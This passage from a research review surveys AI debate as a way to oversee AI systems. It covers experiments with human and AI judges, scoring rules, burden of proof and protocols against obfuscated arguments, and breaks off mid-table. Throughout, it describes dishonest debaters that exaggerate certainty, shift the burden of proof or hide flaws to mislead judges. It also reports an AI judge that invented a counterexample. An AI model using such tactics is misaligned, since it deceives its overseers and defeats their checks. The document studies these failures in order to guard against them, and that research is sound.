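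### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19, a subject people already have opinions about. Experts had checked the claims against journal articles. One true claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. A judge who rightly believes that masks work might reject it because it sounds like an argument against masks.

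Half of the 68 judges accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. They judged 448 debates and 448 consultancies, each lasting three rounds. GPT-4o argued both sides, using sources that the experimenters supplied, and the judges could ask questions.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream judges and sceptics gained almost equally from debate (6.9 and 7.0 points), but with a consultant the mainstream judges lost 7.5 points and the sceptics gained 5.0. The paper emphasises that debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges, but about half of that gap comes from consultancy making them less accurate. Among sceptics the gap was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

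When a consultant argued for a wrong answer to judges who had started with the right one, 39.5% of the mainstream judges kept the right answer, compared with 60.9% of the sceptics. Perhaps the sceptics were more used to resisting confident, well-referenced arguments, but the study didn't test this.

Rahman and colleagues also used AI judges. With no special instructions, the AI judges were right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people. When the researchers told them to answer as particular people with specific beliefs about COVID-19, their accuracy rose to 78.5%.

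### Ten topics with no sources

Carro and colleagues gave the judge nothing to check. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, bioprinted organs and images of black holes. Each debater defended one statement over three rounds, in turns of up to 100 words. The researchers collected 507 human judgments across five experiments. The participants first said what they believed about the general topic, and roughly half of them were wrong.

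In the debate about supersonic aircraft described earlier, the honest debater said that the United States had restricted Concorde, which was already flying passengers. The dishonest debater replied that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner and that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. The conditional claim in this reply is reasonable, but the empirical claim about the aircraft is wrong. The honest debater couldn't show the judge the aircraft, so the judge had to decide whom to believe from the details each side gave and anything the judge remembered.

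Judges' overall accuracy still rose after a debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who had started with the right general belief, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Those who had started with the wrong one gained more, going from 20.0% to 44.4%, but were still wrong more often than right. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, but it increased judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, a bigger rise than after debate (58 to 68).

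Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they had learned from a debate to a new question on the same topic. Another group read a debate about one pair of statements and then chose between a different pair. They were right 58.4% of the time, which wasn't reliably better than guessing.

Some judges moved towards the truth and others moved away from it, which the average gains don't show. The table gives both groups as shares of all judges. Some of the figures for Rahman and colleagues are calculated from the judges' initial and final accuracy and the share who switched.

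| Judges | Corrected by debate | Misled by debate | Corrected by consultancy | Misled by consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | 15.5% | 8.6% | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical | 17.6% | 10.6% | 19.9% | 14.9% |
| Carro and colleagues | 20.7% | 4.3% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

Debate corrected about as many people as consultancy did, but it led far fewer to abandon a right answer, at least among the mainstream judges and in the later study.

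An opponent can also make it harder to persuade judges of the right answer. In the COVID-19 study, consultants defending the right answer persuaded 75% of the judges who had started out wrong, while debates, which always included someone defending the right answer, persuaded only about 45%. Debate still did better overall because half the consultants were defending a wrong answer. If an adviser chose its own answer and was usually right, as in the open consultancy of Elasky and colleagues, adding an opponent might do more harm than good.

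### AI judges and panels

The AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested didn't benefit in the same way. When five commercial models gave their own opinion, they were right 85% to 93% of the time before reading anything. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance, and the other three models' accuracy changed by about three points or less. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

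The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold a right or wrong belief about the topic. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more accurate when its assigned belief was right, but its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% when its assigned belief was wrong. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the judges to answer from the assigned point of view but to change their minds if they heard good enough reasons. A judge that stuck to a false answer may only have been following the instruction to answer from that point of view.

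Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. This fits the results with hidden stories and with commercial models that could already answer most of the questions. It doesn't explain why Gemma got worse, but Gemma may have been too weak to assess the arguments.

They also tried panels of judges. To test voting, they sorted 216 people who had read debates into groups of three and took each group's majority answer. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any method with human judges. Both gains were about 19 points, compared with about 13 for the same people judging individually. Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

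Panels of AI judges mostly did little to improve accuracy. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, and expanding the panels from three judges to seven made no reliable difference. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models and personas. In panels of identical models, outvoted judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

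### Claims that are only probably true

The judges in these experiments chose between two answers, but many empirical claims are uncertain. Suppose two debaters disagree about how likely the program is to run through the next night without leaking a record. The honest debater puts the chance at 98%, which is the best estimate anyone could make. The dishonest debater says 99.99%.

If the debater whose number is closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins whenever there is no leak, which is 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano used these figures to show that training debaters to win as often as possible would teach them to exaggerate. Their solution was to reward debaters with a proper scoring rule, under which a debater maximizes its expected score by reporting its actual probability estimate.

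The logarithmic score is one such rule. A debater's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. In base 2, a probability of 100% scores 0, a probability of 50% scores −1, and the score falls without limit as the probability approaches 0.

| What happens | How likely it is | Score for saying 98% | Score for saying 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 98% | −0.029 | −0.0001 |
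| Leak | 2% | −5.644 | −13.288 |
| Expected score | | −0.141 | −0.266 |

Over 100 nights with two leaks, a dishonest debater who exaggerates gains about 2.8 points in total on the nights without a leak and loses about 15.3 on the two nights with one.

The same is true for any probability. If the true chance is *p* and a debater reports *q*, the expected score is

*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*).

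This is highest when *p*/*q* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which happens only at *q* = *p*. The expected loss from reporting any other value is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here about 0.124. Barnes and Christiano informally describe their rule as measuring how much the evidence favors one debater over the other.

Another common rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 or 0. It is also proper, but these two debaters' expected scores differ by only (0.9999 − 0.98)², or about 0.0004. The logarithmic score gives debaters a much stronger reason to avoid false certainty, which matters if developers care about rare disasters.

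Even the logarithmic score needs many results. The chance of going 34 nights without a leak is about 50%, and after such a run a dishonest debater would be ahead. In training, a model could learn to exaggerate before it was first penalized.

A more serious problem is that somebody has to find out whether there was a leak. If nobody can, the judge's probability has to stand in for the result, and the debater does best by reporting what the judge believes. In the example, the dishonest figure scores better once the judge puts the chance of a leak below about 0.38%, so a debater who can talk the judge down from 2% to 0.3% gains by exaggerating. The rule protects honest debaters from losing because they admit uncertainty, but it doesn't make the judge's belief accurate.

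Michael and colleagues used logarithmic scores for both judges and debaters. A judge's score depended on the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A debater's score depended on the probability the judge gave to that debater's answer, so it rewarded persuasion. Judges averaged −0.89 after human debates and −1.24 after human consultancies. A judge who gave each answer a 50% probability without hearing any arguments would have scored −1. The deduction for extra rounds accounts for at most about 0.2 of the consultancy result. Most of the loss came from judges who were confident and wrong, because a judge who was right 74% of the time and always reported 74% confidence would have averaged −0.83 before the deduction.

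Rahman and colleagues found something similar with Brier scores, where lower is better and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. Their judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. However, some judges reported less than 40% confidence in the answer they had just chosen. With only two answers, confidence in the chosen one should be at least 50%, so anyone scoring judges should probably teach them the scale first.

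### Evidence that shares a fault

Probabilities also make it difficult for a judge to combine several pieces of evidence. Suppose a network monitor watches the program during a test. A program that doesn't leak always passes. If the program leaks and the monitor works, the test catches the leak 90% of the time. But there is a 5% chance that the monitor is broken and records nothing, so a leaking program passes one test with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14.5%.

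A judge who starts at even odds should move to about 7 to 1 against a leak after one clean test. How much additional clean tests should shift those odds depends on whether they used the same monitor.

| Clean tests | Odds against a leak, separate monitors | Odds against a leak, one shared monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 3 | 328 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 10 | Over 200 million to 1 | 20 to 1 |

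If all the tests share a monitor, the odds can never exceed 20 to 1, because extra tests do not change the 5% chance that the monitor is broken. Ten journal articles that rely on the same data have the same weakness, no matter how accurately a debater quotes them.

This is a particular problem for branching debates. Each leaf claim, such as "test 7 recorded no traffic", is true, and the judge can confirm it from the log, but it is a mistake to multiply the results together as if they were independent. An honest debater who knows about the monitor can point this out, or can use Barnes and Christiano's rule that each answer must take the earlier ones as given. A leaking program has a 14.5% chance of passing the first test, a 41% chance of passing the second if it passed the first, and an 86% chance of passing the third if it passed both, so a third clean result is weak evidence that the program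 doesn't leak.

The rule depends on the honest debater knowing that the tests share a monitor. Both debaters are usually copies of one model, so if that model has learned to trust a faulty instrument, neither copy is likely to question it. Judges can also share faults. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority vote will be right about 65% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority vote will be right 60% of the time, and adding more such judges won't help. This may be why larger panels of identical models did no better in Carro and colleagues' experiments.

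### Evidence nobody can explain

Michael and colleagues warn that their debates worked because a few short passages could settle each question. They doubt this would hold for questions that depend on an expert's intuition, a speaker's knowledge of a language or practical skill at a specialised task. Khan and colleagues raise the same concern about knowledge that a model has absorbed in training and can't cite. Barnes and Christiano thought debate probably wouldn't work very well for this kind of knowledge, which is learned from patterns.

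English speakers know that "a big red balloon" sounds right and "a red big balloon" sounds odd, though few could say why. A debater who had to justify this by argument might lose to an opponent with a neat but false rule of grammar. The debater would do better to show the judge how often each phrase appears in a large collection of English writing, which would be good evidence for the claim even without an explanation.

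Some hunches about software could become evidence in the same way. Michael and colleagues expect that debaters arguing about programs will need to run code, and that in unsettled areas of science they might propose experiments for the judge to carry out. A debater who suspects from experience that the program leaks under heavy use could name a test, such as 10,000 simultaneous users, and state the probability of a leak. If the opponent gave a different probability, both could be scored against the test result. Over many tests, the judge could learn how far to trust the debater's hunches without understanding them. This works only for claims that can be tested in time and at an acceptable cost. A client deciding whether to install the program may need to know about a failure that happens once in ten years, which testing may not reveal in time.

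## Who has to prove what, and can a debater shift the burden?

If two debaters argue about a leak too rare for testing to reveal, the defender can say nobody has found one, and the critic can say nobody has ruled one out. Both are right, but the judge still has to pick a winner. The verdict then depends on the burden of proof, which determines who has to support a claim and who loses if the support is missing.

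### Presumptions and burdens

The English logician Richard Whately gave a classic account of presumption and the burden of proof in *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828). A claim has the presumption in its favour if it stands until someone gives a good enough reason against it. The burden of proof then falls on whoever disputes it. Whately thought existing institutions have this advantage, so people who want a change must make the case for it. He compared a speaker who forgets to use the presumption to soldiers who could hold a fortress but march out and lose in the open field. On his view, the client's old software has the presumption, and whoever recommends the new program has to show it is worth installing.

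In *Dialectics* (1977), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher distinguished two burdens of proof. Whoever makes the opening claim keeps the burden of establishing it until the end, while the duty to answer the latest point passes back and forth. Some legal systems draw a similar distinction between the burden of persuasion and the burden of production.

Suppose the defender claims that the program passed 38 tests and shows the judge the log. This meets the burden of production, so the critic now has to give a reason to doubt the log. If the critic shows that someone edited the file after the tests ran, the defender has to explain the edit. The defender has the burden of persuasion throughout, so if the judge still can't tell at the end whether the log is genuine, the defender loses.

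Courts need a rule about who has the burden of proof because a judge can't refuse to decide a case when the facts remain unclear. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, explain that the rule determines which side bears the consequences when a fact isn't proven. Each side usually has to prove its own claims, but there are exceptions for weaker parties such as consumers, and courts can consider how hard it is to prove that something didn't happen.

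A burden also needs a standard, meaning how convinced the judge has to be. *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010) uses four standards from law: a scintilla of evidence, a preponderance of evidence, clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond reasonable doubt. One way to choose a standard is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the program is safe, *C*ₐ the cost of accepting an unsafe program and *C*ᵣ the cost of rejecting a safe one. Accepting it has the lower expected cost if (1 − *p*)*C*ₐ < *p**C*ᵣ, which means

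*p* > *C*ₐ / (*C*ₐ + *C*ᵣ).

If a leak would be 99 times as bad for the client as doing without the program, the judge should accept "The program is safe" only when it is more than 99% likely. Most experiments on debate ask the judge which answer is right, so in effect they use a 50% threshold. Elasky and colleagues give a reason to be stricter in training. Rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model that bad reasoning works, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

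A presumption can also be narrower than Whately's. Many legal systems presume that a person missing for several years is dead, and anyone who disagrees has to produce evidence. Walton notes in *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence* that no single theory of presumption is widely accepted, but in this example, as in Whately's account, one side may rely on a claim until the other side gives a reason not to.

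The judge in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues was told to let Alice use standard definitions and well-known facts from an undergraduate mathematics degree without proving them. If she cited an advanced theorem without a complete proof, the judge had to mark her solution incorrect, and was warned that she might invent theorems. The judge decided which results counted as advanced. Alice could therefore lose with the right answer if she hadn't supported it in the required way.

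### Shifting the burden

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst's rules for reasonable discussion require anyone who puts forward a standpoint to defend it if asked. A speaker can break this rule by shifting the burden ("Prove that the program isn't safe") or by evading it ("Any competent engineer can see that it's safe"). Because the duty begins only when someone asks, speakers don't have to prove everything in advance. In Walton's (2010) example of friends choosing a restaurant, someone who recommends Ricardo's because its food is organic has to give evidence for this only if another person challenges it.

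Language models can shift the burden on request. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025), a study of controlling a model's style, includes burden shifting among its debating styles. The instructions tell the model to treat its own claims as the default, ask opponents to disprove them and demand "an impossibly high standard of proof". One sample speech, about how parents should share responsibilities, includes an announcement that the speaker will shift the burden to the opponent. A judge would probably notice such an announcement, but a debater trained to win would have no reason to make one.

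A critic can also abuse the burden of proof by never accepting an answer. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could return to the same question whenever it was allowed to choose the next topic, so the debate never reached a claim the judge could decide. Their remedy was to deduct a small part of a debater's score for continuing. If neither side is willing to accept the deduction, the debate ends.

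In one debate from the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, Alice had to find every *x* that made three expressions consecutive terms of a geometric sequence. She answered 64 and 1/4. Bob objected that she hadn't proved these were the only solutions. His objection was fair, but Alice had already reduced the problem to a quadratic equation and found both roots. The judge pointed this out and ruled in her favour. A weaker judge might have assumed her proof had a gap just because Bob objected.

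It is often unclear who has the burden. Prakken, Reed and Walton (2005), in *Dialogues About the Burden of Proof*, argue that people can reasonably dispute whether it has shifted, and they extend the rules of a dialogue game so that the players can argue about this too. They also find that such disputes are often really about the exact form of a rule. For example, the debaters might have agreed on either of these:

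1. A program that passes its tests is safe, unless it leaks.
2. A program that passes its tests and doesn't leak is safe.

The two rules give the same answer whenever everyone knows whether the program leaks. When nobody knows, the rules assign the burden differently. Once the defender has shown that the program passed its tests, rule 1 requires the critic to show a leak, whereas rule 2 requires the defender to show that there isn't one. A debater who seems to be tidying up the wording could therefore be shifting the burden. A protocol should fix the definitions and the form of important rules before the debate starts.

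### A fair burden for each kind of claim

None of these theories assigns burdens separately to definitional, conditional and empirical claims, but together they suggest a reasonable way to do it.

| Kind of claim | What its proponent owes | What a critic owes in reply |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | Acceptance of the stipulation by the judge or the other side | A better definition, or an agreement that already fixes the meaning |
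| Conditional | A route from the antecedent to the consequent | A step that fails, or a case where the antecedent is true and the consequent false |
| Empirical | Evidence | Contrary evidence, or a reason to distrust the evidence given |

A debater who stipulates that "safe" means passing 40 tests does not need evidence for that definition, but may need to explain why it suits the question. If the definition comes from the client's contract, showing the judge the clause is enough.

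A defender who claims "If run without network access, the program would leak nothing" has to explain how being offline prevents every kind of leak. The critic can't demand proof that the client's machines are offline, because the defender hasn't said that they are. If the defender later uses the claim to recommend installing the program, they do need to give evidence that the machines are offline.

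Whoever makes an empirical claim needs to give evidence for it, but the burden also depends on who has access to that evidence. If only the agent can read the test log, it would be unfair to require the critic to show that a test failed. A claim like "The program never leaks" is very hard to prove, though a single leak would refute it. The defender could describe the ways data might leave the program and give the critic a copy to test. The critic would then have to name a leak or a route the defender missed.

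This lets a dishonest debater shift the burden in another way, by presenting one kind of claim as another. It might say that a "safe" program is by definition one that never leaks and that this program is obviously safe, so that the second claim, which is empirical, seems to need no evidence. Or it might treat an objection to the conditional as a claim that the machines are online, and demand that the critic prove that they are. A critic can do the same by asking for evidence that "safe" means passing 40 tests. A judge who has identified the kind of claim can reject all three moves.

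### Arguments that stand until someone finds the flaw

Debate protocols also have burden rules, even if their designers don't call them that. In early protocols, a debater who cannot identify a flaw in the opponent's argument loses, according to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). An argument is therefore presumed sound until the opponent identifies a flaw in it. This works if every bad argument contains a flaw that the honest debater can find.

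The rule fails for obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with the question of whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a computer security company published as a challenge. It is the product of two large primes, so the answer is yes, but nobody has published the primes.

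The honest debater says yes, because a quick test shows that the number isn't prime. The test doesn't reveal the factors, so the debater also proves that it works:

1. Lemma *L* is true.
2. If *L* is true, a number that this test calls composite really is composite.

The dishonest debater says no. Any composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so this debater picks a number *X* below the square root and argues as follows. (This version tidies up the original slightly.)

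1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to *X*.
2. It has no prime factor between *X* and its square root.

Both debaters can run the test, so they know that one of these claims is false. But the dishonest debater has chosen *X* so that the smaller factor is equally likely to be on either side of it. The honest debater can't tell which claim to attack without knowing roughly where the factor is. Whichever claim the honest debater picks, the opponent divides that range in two again. Even a judge who checked a billion possible factors at random would almost certainly miss the right one.

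The dishonest debater has shifted the burden by splitting the claim, without breaking any rule. It first had to show that the number is prime, but now the honest debater has to find the factor, which is much harder.

Reversing the rule wouldn't help much on its own. If an argument failed whenever the opponent said it probably contained a mistake somewhere, the dishonest debater could use this objection against the proof of the test. The judge would see two long arguments, each with an opponent who claims it is wrong but can't say where. Every step the judge checked in the honest argument would be correct, and so would almost every step in the dishonest one.

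Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in the proof of the test would be fairly easy to find, whereas a factor of a 617-digit number would not. The opponent's failure to find a mistake is therefore good evidence for the proof, but the honest debater's failure to find a factor is no evidence that the number is prime. If a search would find an existing flaw with probability *d*, and never reports one that isn't there, an unsuccessful search multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − *d*. The odds fall to a twentieth when *d* is 95% but hardly change when *d* is close to zero.

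So the presumption in favour of an unrefuted argument is reasonable only if the opponent would probably have found any flaw, and the debaters may have to argue about whether that is true. Prakken and colleagues describe this kind of dispute about the burden of proof. Barnes and Christiano include it in their definition of the problem, where an argument is obfuscated only if the honest debater can't convince the judge that a flaw in the honest argument would have been found.

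They think this often happens outside mathematics. They could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including ones about a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The method is the same as in the formal construction with material conditionals, but it uses claims about physics. One commenter noticed that in the ball problem the honest debater had doubted every part equally, as would someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

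The same commenter suggested that the honest debater should start a debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the debater's reasons for calling it obfuscated might rest on experience with similar problems, which is hard to defend in a debate.

### Requiring the whole argument

Another commenter suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate, so that each could quote unsupported steps from the other's. Barnes replied that this works only for arguments short enough to write down.

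Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, involves a similar trade-off. Alice has to write out all her reasoning, so Bob can find a false step by checking each one. In the RSA-2048 debate, the honest debater could write out every step of the quick test, but the dishonest debater would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which would take far too long.

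An argument still stands if Bob finds no flaw, but Alice has to make it possible for him to find one. If solving the problem takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs a number of steps proportional to *T* log *T*. If *T* is a million, that is about 20 million steps, ignoring constant factors. The 2018 theorem, by contrast, allowed protocols in which the honest debater can win only by searching every possible solution.

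The main assumption is that a written argument of manageable length exists and that people could confirm it with enough study. For a large computer program, Alice would need to document why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This loses much of debate's original appeal, which was that the debaters would never have to write out most of the argument.

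### Making the prover find the mistake

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) return to branching debates but reverse the burden of proof. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is, without having to say which is false. Alice then has to pick one and say whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

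Suppose Alice is defending the false claim that RSA-2048 is prime. She lists 100 ranges of numbers, each equally likely to contain the smaller factor, and claims that every range is empty. Bob says that each range is 99% likely to be empty, but that there is no chance they all are. He believes both statements, and they are consistent with his view that the number isn't prime.

In a simplified version with one round, Alice's payoff for saying that a figure is too low is the truth (1 or 0) minus Bob's probability. If she says this about one of the ranges, she gains 0.01 if the range is empty and loses 0.99 if it isn't. On average she gains

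0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

She would also average zero if she said the figure was too high. To average more than zero, she would need to know where the factor is, so she has the same problem she tried to create for Bob.

The full protocol has several rounds. In each one, Alice can also win points by predicting how Bob's new estimates will conflict with his previous one, and the possible reward grows each round. The judge's own answer settles the final round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that gives estimates she can't distinguish from the truth, without needing vastly more computation than she does. But in their bound, Bob's computation grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of smaller claims in each round, and that factor is about a billion for ten claims.

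Reversing the burden makes it harder to defend a true claim. Suppose an honest Alice has a correct proof with 100 steps, all necessary. A dishonest Bob can give the same estimates as before, saying that each step is 99% likely to be right but that exactly one is wrong. Alice knows all his figures are too low, but she gains only 0.01 whichever step she picks, even though Bob was completely wrong about the conclusion.

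The theorem therefore requires Alice's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. For a proof with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100. An honest Alice can guarantee herself an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) in a debate with *d* levels. With three levels, this is 1/256 if ρ is 4, but 1/100,000,000 if ρ is 100.

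An early version of the proof mistakenly defined stability using conditional probabilities. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the mistake, and joined the paper. The corrected definition uses the probability of each claim on its own.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain that Alice can always find a stable argument if enough independent pieces of evidence support her basic claims. Even if one piece is wrong, most of the others will still support the conclusion. But somebody has to know that the pieces are independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge could tell that even three pieces are. For example, ten clean tests that all used the same faulty network monitor would not make a stable argument, because they are not independent.

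The proof also assumes that Alice can answer every claim she makes, and that she and Bob know the same things. A commenter asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving replied that the two are meant to be copies of one model or something similar. If Alice were a stronger or very different model, she might be able to steer the debate toward points on which Bob couldn't defend himself.

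Barnes admired the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. Any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step, is too unstable for the protocol, and she doubted that the protocol solved her original examples. She thought people could always have avoided accepting false claims by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part was recognising honest arguments with the same structure. Jacob Pfau of the UK's AI Security Institute disagreed, and thought many people who knew about the problem should find the result significant.

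Pfau also proposed a test question for which stable arguments might be hard to find: "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" The debaters would see the textbook's proof but the judge wouldn't. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that was also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. It is unclear what would count as independent evidence of that.

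According to Buhl and colleagues, the protocol gives no answer when stability fails. Unlike a court, a company deciding whether to install a program can leave the question unanswered. If Alice loses, the company should treat her claim as unproven, since she might have been right but had no stable way to show it. If the protocol gave no answer to most of the questions people care about, it would be safe but not very useful.

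### Objecting that an argument is too sensitive

Li and colleagues published another protocol for the same class of problems in October 2026. Alice again divides her claim into parts, but now also says whether each part is true. Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. If he is right, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks one part at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that part.

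In their example, Alice claims that a majority of 99 papers, meaning at least 50, support a statistical assumption. Suppose she says that 66 papers support it. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 really do, so she must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. Bob has about a 1/4 chance of choosing one of these if he picks at random. If Alice instead says that exactly 50 papers support it, her conclusion could be false with only one lie among them, so Bob may have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

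The last column below shows how many different papers Bob would need to check to have at least a 95% chance of finding a lie, if Alice tells as few lies as possible.

| Papers Alice says support the claim | Fewest lies if the conclusion is false | Chance that one check finds a lie | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 10 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 21 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 48 |

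Bob only needs to understand how the parts of Alice's argument combine, not which papers she is lying about. This makes the approach a good answer to obfuscation. Alice can't gain by hiding a lie where neither of them can find it, because Bob never tries to find it by reasoning.

The measure of sensitivity, which mathematicians call fractional block sensitivity, is equivalent to ρ in the prover-estimator protocol. It is about 4 when Alice claims 66 papers and 50 when she claims 50. If it is at most ρ at each of *d* levels, one debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that probability is at least 1/64, so about 190 repetitions would give a 95% chance of catching the false claim. Checking every leaf claim could mean judging nearly a million of them (99³).

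This protocol gives honest debaters a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate does. Following the rules honestly is each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy can depend on how Alice plays, and he wins only on average over many questions.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only access to human judgment is through questions and answers. For some arguments, the number of questions any such protocol needs grows with ρ^*d*. The proof assumes that all the leaf claims are different. Getting around the limit would require knowing something about how people reach their judgments, much as reading a program's code can reveal more than seeing its outputs. Li and colleagues doubt that the classic methods for using this kind of knowledge would work on people.

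These are the burden rules and main assumptions of the four protocols.

| Protocol | Who loses if nobody can find a flaw? | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Early debate | The critic | The honest debater can find any flaw, however much computation it takes |
| Doubly-efficient debate | The critic, but Alice must write out her full argument | The argument is short enough to write, and people could check it |
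| Prover-estimator debate | Alice | She has a stable argument and can answer each part of it, and Bob knows what she knows |
| Sensitivity-based debate | Alice if her argument is too sensitive; otherwise random checks decide | Her argument has low sensitivity, she can answer each part, and everyone accepts the rule for combining the parts |

The last two protocols are better suited to claims with low sensitivity, such as an empirical claim with many independent pieces of evidence behind it. But if "safe" means passing all 40 tests, the claim that the program is safe has a sensitivity of 40, because one false entry in the log would make it wrong. With a limit of 4, Bob would win at once even if the program had passed every test. A conditional claim that depends on a chain of 12 steps has a sensitivity of 12 for the same reason.

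A designer could raise the limit to 40 and run more checks, which is easy with a single test log, but the extra work grows quickly in a debate with several levels. Alternatively, the parties could define "safe" as passing at least 30 tests. If Alice then said that the program had passed all 40, she would have to lie about at least 11 tests to hide a failure to meet the definition, and the sensitivity would fall to about 3.6. The claim would be easier to debate, but the client might get a worse program.

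Li and colleagues think it is natural to distrust an argument that relies on many imprecise human judgments and would fail if one of them were wrong. This seems right for a review of research papers. It is less convincing for a contract that requires every test to pass, because there the definition makes the argument depend on every judgment, and the judgments may be very precise.

### Do AI judges follow burden rules?

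All these rules depend on a judge to apply them, and Linna and Linna doubt that language models can do this reliably in court. To rule that a claim is unproven, a judge has to recognise that the evidence is too weak, but models are often very confident when they are wrong. If a judge reports 99% confidence in most of its verdicts, raising the standard of proof from 50% to 95% will change very few of them. Linna and Linna's argument is conceptual, though, and they didn't test any models.

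No published experiment appears to have changed only the burden of proof in an AI judge's instructions and measured the effect on its verdicts. Elasky and colleagues came closest. They gave a judge of computer programs a detailed set of instructions and then a simpler set that left out four clauses, including one on the standard of proof and one telling the judge to lean towards "correct". Debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points with the detailed instructions and by 7.3 with the simpler ones, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect programs. The other two omissions could also have affected the gap, so the result doesn't show what the burden of proof contributed.

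Elasky and colleagues simplified the judge's instructions because the judge had started to invent evidence. In one debate, the program was correct and both debaters described it accurately. The judge still rejected it, saying that it would overwrite the last item in a list, although the line before the supposed mistake prevented this. The earlier, more detailed instructions had told the judge to construct its own counterexample, and they suspect that this encouraged it to make one up. It might be safer to require the critic to produce the counterexample and the judge only to check it.

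*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested something closer to a presumption. AI judges had to decide whether documents were still current, and some also received an incomplete record. With the record, they missed problems they had caught from the texts alone. When they were warned that the record was incomplete, or when it was given less authority, Gemini and GPT-5.5 again caught most or all of these problems. Claude caught seven of the eight it had missed, though with so few cases this could be chance.

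But false alarms also rose back to about their level without the record. The three judges seemed to have switched from trusting the record to ignoring it, when the warning should only have made them more careful. A judge who treated a test log this way would accept every entry until the critic questioned one, then disregard the whole log. A dishonest critic could exploit this by casting doubt on a single entry.

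## What errors do judges make, and do they depend on the kind of claim?

Judges can misjudge evidence, for example by trusting a whole test log and then disregarding all of it because of one doubtful entry. They can also lose track of an agreed definition or reason badly from a supposition. To compare these errors, an experiment would need to change only the kind of claim and keep the judge, the debaters and the difficulty of the questions the same. The closest experiments compare whole tasks, such as logic puzzles and questions about stories, which also differ in many other ways.

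*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports the widest comparison. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides of questions from nine tasks, and four models, all of them far behind today's best, judged the debates. In three tasks, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see. Five others covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions, and the judge could see everything the debaters could. The ninth used images. This table compares how judges did after a debate with how they did when answering alone.

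| Judge | Tasks with a hidden article | Text tasks with nothing hidden |
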